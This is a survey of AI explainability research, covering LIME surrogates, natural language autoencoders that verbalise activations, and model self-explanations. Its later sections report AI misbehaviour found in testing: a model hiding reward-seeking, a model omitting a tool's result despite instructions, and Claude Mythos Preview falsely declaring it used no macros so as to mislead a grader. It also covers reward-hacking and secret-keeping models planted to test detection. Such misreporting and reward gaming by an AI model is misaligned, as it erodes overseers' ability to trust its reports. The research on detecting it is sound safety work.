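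Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and replacing opaque models with simple ones where the stakes are high. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as the opaque model COMPAS. It is hard to object to replacing an opaque model when a simple one is equally accurate, but this advice is less useful for language models, because nobody knows how to replace them with a few rules.

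Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the general complaint the rationalisation objection. People rationalise when they give a respectable reason for something they did from another motive. In the same way, critics say, a surrogate justifies an output without showing what produced it. Fleisher sets out the argument like this:

1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the original model.
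2. Its outputs sometimes differ from the model's.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not give much understanding.
4. So surrogates do not give much understanding.

### Vampire bats and linear equations

Fleisher grants that surrogates have both faults but argues that they can still give understanding, since good scientific models have the same faults. For example, vampire bats sometimes share blood with bats that have failed to find any. Biologists explain how this generosity could evolve by modelling it as a repeated two-player game in which each player does better over time if they return favours. The model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would make the effect of returning favours hard to see.

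Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods have similar benefits. The bank's model may be too complicated to follow, but an applicant can follow an equation with two terms. The equation leaves out years in the job, which shows that this input made no important difference. It also focuses on small changes, which applicants are more likely to be able to make.

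A false model can easily be simple, so Fleisher counts these benefits as evidence of a good idealisation only when the surrogate also predicts well. He concedes that many current surrogates may lack this support. LIME's results about which inputs mattered often differ from those of SHAP, a popular method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. He concludes that nothing in principle stops surrogates from giving understanding.

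That is enough to defeat the rationalisation objection as a general argument, but it doesn't show that our applicant understands the refusal. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure and have a better equation to use there, whereas the applicant doesn't know that the loan equation fails for people without debts.

### Sullivan's criteria

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled nitrogen pollution by assuming that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The assumption simplified the calculation but put too much of the blame on farms, and it was later removed from the model. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares this failure with the success of the ideal gas law and proposes criteria for telling a successful idealisation from a deceptive explanation. The criteria concern the explanation's purpose, the kind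 of idealisation, the values behind it, the rules for testing whether it meets those values, and how the explanation reaches the user.

To explain why the applicant was refused, the equation only has to be right about the bank's model, but to help them get a loan next time, it also has to be right about the world. For example, the applicant might earn more by changing employer, but that would reset their years in the job to zero. The equation ignores this connection, so it could be a fair account of the refusal and still be poor advice.

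Sullivan's working hypothesis is that LIME is meant to idealise in the way Strevens describes, distorting only what makes no difference to the outcome. The values behind this kind of idealisation are simplicity and isolating the factors that do make a difference. Sullivan offers three possible rules for testing whether a surrogate achieves this, and they can be applied to the loan equation.

| Rule | What it requires | Result for the loan equation |
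|---|---|---|
| Map | The surrogate and the model give the same output for every input. | It fails. The two reach opposite decisions about the applicant with no debt. |
| Elimination | The model's decision stays the same without the inputs that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. | It passes if the bank's model still refuses the loan when it has no figure for years in the job. |
| Prob | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold. | The decisions match for six of the seven applications, or 86%, which passes a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.9. |

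The 86% depends heavily on which applications we count, and would be 100% without the two distant ones. Sullivan thinks even 0.8 may be too low to support a causal claim, and cites a comparison in which the best surrogate method reached only about 85% agreement. Elimination seems the most useful rule for an applicant who wants to know why they were refused, because a surrogate can satisfy the map rule while using the wrong inputs. But someone has to check elimination separately for each decision, and Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests for it.

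To present the equation honestly, the bank still has to tell the applicant that it holds only for small changes. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) describe a worse failure in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. A bank tells a woman that she would have got her loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request, but deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. Everything the bank told her may be true, so a more accurate surrogate would not solve the problem.

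By these criteria, the loan equation is a reasonable idealisation for someone who wants to know why the model refused the loan and who knows the equation's limits, but it is deceptive as advice to pay off the debt. Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP are both at risk of failing, and suggests using several methods together, much as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Attacks that researchers designed to hide a model's most important input from LIME did not work against SHAP. But researchers have not agreed on how to combine conflicting surrogates, and seeing several explanations at once can confuse people.

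### The true part of a false model

Fleisher's defence leaves open the question on which Elgin and Strevens disagree, whether falsehoods can themselves give understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that only the true parts have epistemic value, meaning value for knowing or understanding something, and that the false parts are a convenience. Like Strevens, they use the example of an ideal gas. An equation that takes account of the forces between molecules is

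$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \frac{D}{V^3} + \cdots$$

where $P$, $V$ and $T$ are the pressure, volume and temperature of $N$ molecules, and $k$ is a constant. $B$ accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, $C$ for those among triplets, and so on. In a hot, thin gas, $V$ is so large that all these terms nearly vanish, which leaves the ideal gas law. Physicists can therefore learn that the interactions don't matter without ever pretending that they don't exist, though the calculation is longer. If the terms did not vanish, the pretence would mislead them.

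One objection is that people might never notice that the interactions between gas molecules are irrelevant without the simpler model. Sullivan and Khalifa reply that almost any falsehood could help somebody in this way. They imagine people who realise that Einstein's IQ has no effect on a gas only by pretending that the molecules are a community that has banished Einstein. The pretence helps these people, but it would be odd to say it has epistemic value.

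The loan equation has a similar structure. If the bank's score changes smoothly near the application, then

$$f(x + \Delta) = f(x) + 0.03\,\Delta_{\text{income}} - 0.02\,\Delta_{\text{debt}} + \text{terms in } \Delta^2, \Delta^3, \ldots$$

and the later terms nearly vanish when the changes are small. The applicant learns something true from the two slopes, which the bank could also have found by querying its model directly. The pretence that the slopes are the same everywhere makes the equation easy to use, and it also produces the mistake about paying off the debt. On this view, the applicant understands how the score responds to small changes, but not how the model calculates it.

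In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez doubts that we can judge surrogates by what they share with the original model. He focuses on surrogates that describe a model's overall behaviour and are simple enough for lay people, such as short decision trees. Scientists often idealise because a full calculation is beyond them, and hope to restore the missing detail later. Restoring all the detail to a surrogate, however, would just recreate the model it was meant to explain. Páez argues that surrogates also can't be the kind of idealisation in which scientists keep only the factors that make a difference, because the usual methods produce many equally accurate surrogates that rely on different inputs.

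He concludes that surrogates are tools, valuable because they help particular people use a model and draw correct inferences about it. A surrogate must approximate the model reasonably well, and researchers must test whether people understand it. In one of his examples, researchers extracted a decision tree from a model for predicting diabetes. People answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules.

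When many surrogates are equally accurate, that is a good reason not to trust any one of them without further tests, but there may still be a fact about which is right. Anyone who can query the bank's model can remove an input and see whether the decision changes. Páez also suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to decide which habits to change. But the tree shows what would change the model's prediction, not what would change a patient's risk of the disease, and he acknowledges that such trees don't supply the causal information needed for that.

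### Failures nearby and on unfamiliar data

The loan equation was accurate near the application because we chose the figures that way. In practice, a surrogate can be least accurate where someone wants an explanation. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small network to sort points into two classes and picked 50 points for which it gave the classes nearly equal probabilities. Burger then fitted a simple logistic model, the surrogate, to 3,000 samples around each point. The average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the chosen point, a typical error of about 33 percentage points. Only about 4% of samples with that spread fall so close to the centre, so the larger errors there had little effect on the overall average.

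This experiment shows that good average agreement between a stand-in and the model is weak evidence about the one case a person has asked about. It doesn't show that LIME usually fails near the point being explained, because Burger chose difficult points and did not use LIME's weighting.

The altered copies can also be unrealistic. Burger applied two common ways of generating them to American census records, and about 73% of the results were physically impossible because they broke rules such as those against negative ages and negative capital gains. A surrogate that learns from such copies partly describes how a model responds to people who could not exist. In another experiment, with 250 census records, changing how LIME drew its samples altered the weights in its equations but changed their accuracy in predicting the model's output much less. Two applicants with identical records could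 therefore receive different reasons from equations that are about equally accurate.

Researchers who simplify a network's internals have found similar failures on unfamiliar data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They compressed the representations each network uses to match brackets to as few as four dimensions. The simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but often gave different answers on new ones, where the original was still almost perfect. Another simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more than ten deep. Someone who studied only the simplified networks could therefore have underestimated or overestimated what the original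 could do. Simplified versions of larger models trained on Java code were also less faithful to the originals on other programming languages.

Faithfulness also depends on how far the new data differ from the old. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines tools that re-express a network's activations as features, in two small, older language models. The tools lost less faithfulness on text from a different period than on text from a different field or text designed to cause trouble.

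Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) tests whether cheap models can stand in for an expensive one in identifying which parts of a text influenced the expensive model's output. Explanations from two small Qwen models were over 90% faithful to explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o on six tasks, including judging film reviews and detecting fake news. Using the small models could make explanations much cheaper. But the score measured agreement with the GPT-4o explanations, so if those were wrong about how GPT-4o reached its answers, a small model could score well by repeating their mistakes.

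## Written descriptions of a model's internal states

LIME's equation describes how a model's output changes with its input, but not what happens in between. Researchers have also tried to describe a model's internal states in words, by having one language model write about another's activations. These descriptions are as easy to read as the story that a model took "kill" as a threat, but the language model writing them has access to the activations as well as the behaviour. How much we should trust them depends on how researchers check them.

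### Labels for neurons and features

Early work of this kind described single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and write a short label for what the passages had in common. GPT-4 then predicted from the label alone how active the neuron would be at each token of a passage. The researchers scored the label by how well these predictions matched the neuron's real activity.

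They labelled all 307,200 neurons in this way. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the vast majority scored poorly. Even a high score doesn't show what a neuron does for the model. OpenAI's announcement under the same title gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Its activity might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases, because the test compares the label only with the text that activates the neuron, not with the later effects of that activity.

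Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined the top 0.6% of these labels by GPT-4's own scoring. Neurons were active in 64% of the cases where their labels implied they would be, and the labels covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. The researchers also intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that they had the causal role their labels suggested. Later work, such as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), applies automatic labelling to features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons.

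### From an activation to words and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes a single activation, at one layer and one point in a text, whereas a label describes what a neuron or feature responds to in general. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method.

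An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers insert the activation into this prompt where the numbers for one token would normally go, and the verbaliser writes four or five snippets of text about it. The reconstructor stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives the description, but not the activation or the original text, and turns the description back into a list of numbers. The closer this list is to the original activation, the better the description is judged to be.

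Unmodified copies of the model can't do this. They were not trained on inputs with a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, in which they gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at random points and asked it to write down what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next token. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations at the same points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus was given only the passages, so its summaries were guesses about the activations.

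After the warm start, the pair trains without any more summaries. The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that lead to accurate reconstructions. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from whatever the verbaliser now writes. An added penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to that of the warm start. If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor, $h$ an activation and $z$ a description, training tries to reduce the loss

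$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

which is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

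Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and we tested an NLA on the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Their average is $(0, 0)$, and each is at a squared distance of 1 from it. If the reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.6)$ for $(1, 0)$, the squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.40$. If it returns $(-0.96, 0.28)$ for $(-1, 0)$, the squared error is $0.04^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.08$. The loss is the average of the two errors, 0.24, so the FVE is $1 - 0.24/1 = 0.76$. We can calculate this without knowing what either description said or whether it was true.

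NLAs typically reach an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs without a warm start the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose. This doesn't seem to have happened in the finished NLAs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their snippets or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

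### A rabbit, a rigged tool and a reward

When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found that the older Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares the rhyme before it starts the second line. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6 at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that Opus 4.6 does the same.

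To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. The difference between the two gave them a direction, $\Delta$, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

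This intervention, called steering, adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, with a strength set by $\alpha$. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line on "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, or that the model may spread it over several tokens. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing the activation at the layer where earlier work had located the plan did consistently produce "mouse".

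The steering shows that whatever the reconstructor associates with "rabbit" at the line break can affect the rhyme. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere.

An experiment on rewards avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't write) showed a formula that rewards even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did mention that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at a single token of the system prompt, and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often,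 and more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit didn't add "odd" or any particular number to the descriptions, so the vector must have affected something the model uses to choose its answer. However, the model's switch to even numbers depends on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

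The researchers tested another description without editing it. During checks before the release of Opus 4.6, they gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and then relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model was registering the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

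An attribution graph supported the account of the early answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than features for the tool's 92. The graph is good evidence about where 491 came from, but much weaker evidence about whether "deception" was the right word for anything in the model, since a conflict between two numbers would have produced the same arrows.

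### What the descriptions get wrong

Even the description that helped with the rhyme contained falsehoods. It quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fluent statements that the evidence doesn't support are called confabulations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions of ordinary texts by having another model split them into claims and compare each claim with the text. Claims about a text's theme were correct much more often than claims about specifics. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

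Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, from an NLA for a small Qwen model. The text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that somebody's real name was coming up, but gave three different names, all wrong.

The rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat throughout training, although there was some reason to expect it to fall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the results were noisy. The quality of the writing declined during training, but other models could infer more from the descriptions about the text or about what the model would do.

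The researchers found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They use recurrence as a guide in their own work, but they could test it only on claims about the text, because they had no passage against which to check claims about the model's processing, such as that it planned a rhyme or relied on an earlier answer.

### Identifying a state and saying what it does

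Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction is no evidence for claims about processing. Rebuilding an activation requires information about which activation it is, but not about what it does in the model. A description can therefore identify a state while being wrong about its role.

In their example, a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The part about the words is an identifying clause. The reconstructor can use it to work out roughly where the activation lies among all possible activations, because apologetic wording has a recognisable effect on activations. The part about softening bad news is a characterising clause, because it describes the state's purpose to the reader.

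Suppose the characterising clause is true, and we either delete it or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. In the simplest case, either change makes almost no difference to the reconstruction, because the identifying clause already gives the reconstructor everything it can use. The errors below are invented to show this case.

| Description | Reconstruction error | What should happen if we suppress the state |
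|---|---|---|
| Active on "sorry" and "unfortunately"; the model is deciding to soften bad news | 0.30 | The model gives bad news more bluntly. |
| Active on "sorry" and "unfortunately" | 0.30 | The description gives no prediction. |
| Active on "sorry" and "unfortunately"; the model is estimating the reader's social class | 0.31 | The model adapts less to the reader's class. |

These descriptions would get nearly the same reconstruction score, but an intervention could distinguish them. If suppressing the state made the model blunter, that would support the claim about softening and weaken the claim about social class.

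In practice, a characterising clause may well change the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the clause is then rewarded only for moving the rebuilt activation closer to the original. If apologies tend to occur in the same kinds of text as remarks about social class, a false clause about class could improve the score. For the same reason, they aren't reassured by the finding that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. All of the deleted claims were about the text, and false claims close to the subject mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the score measured closeness rather than truth.

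In the steering experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" altered what the model did, which seems to count against Šekrst and Geld. They accept this result but attribute it to the steering, which is an intervention, rather than to the reconstruction score. They also think it supports a weaker conclusion than the developers' claim that the description had captured the model's belief about which numbers were rewarded. The added vector may have worked like an extra line in the prompt, in which case the state could be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

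The two kinds of clause aren't always separable. The claim that a model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" both identifies a state by the word "rabbit" and predicts what the model will write. The argument also shows only that a high FVE gives us no reason to believe characterising clauses, not that they are usually false. For the model that refused to help with a frozen process, an NLA's description at the word "kill" might mention violence and a possible threat. The mention of violence could be accurate even if the phrase "Can you help me" had caused the refusal.

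Denamganaï (2026) proves a similar conclusion in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If a verbaliser swapped the words "sharpen" and "soften" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the state, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but people who read the descriptions would believe the opposite of the truth. A reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that people interpret the words in the way the reconstructor uses them.

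Denamganaï also tested what readers can learn from real descriptions, using NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and nearly 100 conversations for each. For every conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that differed in one or two claims. Another model then had to pick out the true account. Its scores were scaled so that 0 was its performance with descriptions from the wrong conversations and 100 was perfect. It scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma when it read the NLA's descriptions, and between 92 and 100 when it read the conversation itself. Matching a description to its conversation was much easier than using it to pick out the true account.

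In these tests a reader could have consulted the conversation instead of the description, so Denamganaï added a test where the conversation wouldn't help. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether it had changed the answer. A probe, a simple formula fitted to activations, could detect from the activation whether the hint had changed the answer. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little from them about its effect. The activation therefore contained information about the cause of the answer that the descriptions left out.

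### Treating descriptions as hypotheses

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, explains that the developers read descriptions for themes and try to confirm what they find by other means before fully trusting it. In the tool-call case, for example, a description suggested an early answer and an attribution graph supported it. Getting ideas from a description takes fewer resources than getting them from a graph, but an NLA still writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

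Šekrst and Geld think this advice is "sound exactly where it is least needed". Researchers can check an explanation of an arithmetic answer in several ways. They have far fewer ways to check whether a model has a hidden aim or is strategically deceiving them, yet these are the cases where people most want a tool that reads internal states. Without an independent check, such explanations remain hypotheses, and the developers' own measurements of whether models privately suspect they are being tested have the same problem.

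In one training task the developers describe, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to the script declaring that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. The script shows that the declaration was false, but not whether the model wrote it to fool a grader.

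Researchers can partly get round this by planting an aim in a model and seeing whether an NLA helps to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents and behaved oddly as a result, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. AI agents had to find the cause of this behaviour. Agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent started from a recipe containing chocolate, for which the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "known reward model biases". Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer covered particular biases but not the general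 idea behind them.

This is evidence that descriptions can lead an investigator to a hidden cause, though most attempts failed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, had more success with a simpler secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a particular word, and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

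But planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted in *Would this change your answer?* They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Agents that could also read NLA descriptions did no better than agents that saw only the conversation. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the original NLA study, so hostility towards the method is unlikely to explain the result.

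Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A planted secret often appears in a description as something out of place, such as a word nobody has mentioned, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the description mentions along with much else. The descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the model's behaviour. They usually named both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent had to guess that one caused the other. This is close to what Šekrst and Geld's argument would lead us to expect.

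The same paper questions how much NLAs help even as a source of hypotheses. It examined four published cases, including the rhyme and the rigged tool, and found that a Claude Opus model could guess each cause from an account of the behaviour alone. This makes the cases weaker evidence that NLAs reveal causes nobody would have thought of. A description could still help by drawing attention to one of several obvious guesses, but the experiments on prompt changes give little sign that it does.

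Šekrst and Geld would keep NLAs but change how researchers report their output. They want identifying and characterising clauses in separate fields, so readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports. Researchers would test a sample of the characterising clauses by editing them and steering the model with the difference, as in the rhyme experiment. They would also publish the rate of false claims about the text and treat it as the minimum error rate to expect in claims about processing.

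### Changing how the descriptions come about

Since the verbaliser learns to write from Claude's guesses, it might keep repeating them regardless of what the activations contain. Zhang and Turner tested this by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on altered guesses. In one version, every guess ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence from all descriptions in fewer than 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the guesses, the share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

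False guesses were much harder to remove. Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write false statements related to each passage, and trained an NLA on them. After the warm start, its FVE was only 0.33, against 0.61 for a normal NLA. By the end of reinforcement learning, its FVE was almost as high as the normal NLA's, at 0.68 against 0.70. But a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, meaning true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's figure had itself fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

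The two NLAs may have scored alike because both usually got the last token of the passage right. Claude had tended to quote that token correctly even when told to write falsehoods. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have carried information, if Claude invented different falsehoods for different kinds of text and the reconstructor learned the pattern. These were small experiments on an older model, and the Opus 4.6 NLA makes far fewer false claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61. But the experiments show that an NLA can have a high FVE while nearly everything it writes is false.

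Lek and colleagues found that reconstruction and confabulation increased together when they trained NLAs for three open models. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. The descriptions were still informative enough for another model that read only them to answer questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties with 79% to 86% accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in their Claude models, so the rise in confabulation may depend on the model or on how researchers count claims.

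Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss itself. If both the activation and the reconstruction have length 1, the lowest average loss that any reconstructor can achieve for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that the description could refer to. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, which point up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the best possible loss is 2. A description that truthfully narrows them down to left or right should count as an improvement, but left and right also average to zero, and the loss is still 2. The verbaliser gets no reward for this true and useful information.

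Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and asks the reconstructor to recover the original with the help of the description. If the noisy version lies between "up" and "right", a description saying that the answer is left or right is enough to identify the original as "right". A description can therefore be rewarded for ruling out possibilities even when it leaves the average unchanged. The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method on the share of claims that the text does not support and on accuracy in answering questions about the text.

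| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard NLA | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions contained fewer false claims and were no less informative, but most of their claims still lacked support. Like the standard method, Flow-NLA rewards descriptions for helping to recover an activation, so Šekrst and Geld's objection to that method also applies to it.

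*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes changing the model under study instead. Dingeto first took a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true figure is probably higher, because the test often failed to detect information that Dingeto knew was in the activation. Much of the specific detail seemed to be missing from the activation, in which case no verbaliser could have reported it reliably.

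In small artificial worlds where Dingeto knew every fact, the standard method led the verbaliser and reconstructor to develop private codes. False wording helped to rebuild the activation, as if two people had agreed that "mirror" would stand for "lamp". When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the false wording mostly stopped helping, while true claims still helped. Denamganaï found signs of such codes in the Gemma NLA but not in the Qwen one, and they didn't explain why readers had trouble telling true accounts from false ones.

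Dingeto's remedy is to choose some facts in advance and train the model to keep them easy to read from its activations. Simple predictors are trained to recover these facts from the activations, and the model's weights are adjusted to make the predictors more accurate. Descriptions from new NLAs for the artificial worlds then gave these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, 44% of the words that a new NLA reported as present were actually there, compared with 6% without the extra training. A separate probe was more reliable than the NLA's prose. Given a true claim and a false one, it rated the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% on the ordinary model. Any loss in the model's ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from zero.

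The method works only for facts chosen beforehand, and developers must continue the extra training because the facts become harder to read within a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning. It also ensures only that the activation contains a fact. When Dingeto altered the activation to test whether the model was using the chosen facts, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

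## A model's own account of why it acted

People who want to know why somebody did something usually ask them. They can ask a language model too, without needing its weights or a second model that describes its activations. If the user with the frozen program asked why the model had refused, it might reply that it had taken "kill" as a threat to somebody. Most people would have guessed this, but the guess sounds more like testimony when it comes from the model.

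Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought that developers can read. Unlike reasons given afterwards, this reasoning can help produce the answer.

### How a model comes to give reasons

When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model continues the text of the conversation, including that answer, just as it would continue any other text. Its training data contained many explanations by people, so it is good at writing what a person would say about such an answer. The activations behind the original answer can still influence the explanation, but ordinary training never checks whether the explanation describes them accurately.

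Developers first got chains of thought by asking models to think step by step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this improves performance and moves more of the relevant computation into language, although the text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else a model writes. Reasoning models learn to write much longer chains of thought through reinforcement learning. If $x$ is a question, $c$ a chain of thought and $a$ the answer, the simplest version of this training adjusts the model $\pi$ to increase

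$$\mathbb{E}_{\,c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, c)}\,[\,r(a)\,]$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for the answer. The reward doesn't depend on whether $c$ is true. Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly because the right option is the longest one. A chain of thought that admits this and one that cites the patient's symptoms earn the same reward, so training encourages both. Rewarding good answers does favour useful reasoning, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps earns nothing if it leaves them out.

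### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A model's explanation of how it did even a simple sum can be wrong. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, but Lindsey and colleagues traced its computation and found that it had worked out a rough total and the last digit by separate routes. On the first route, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the model's answer.

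The researchers found the same features when they asked the model for an explanation in conversation as when they gave it only the sum, so the conversation had not made it switch to the schoolbook method.

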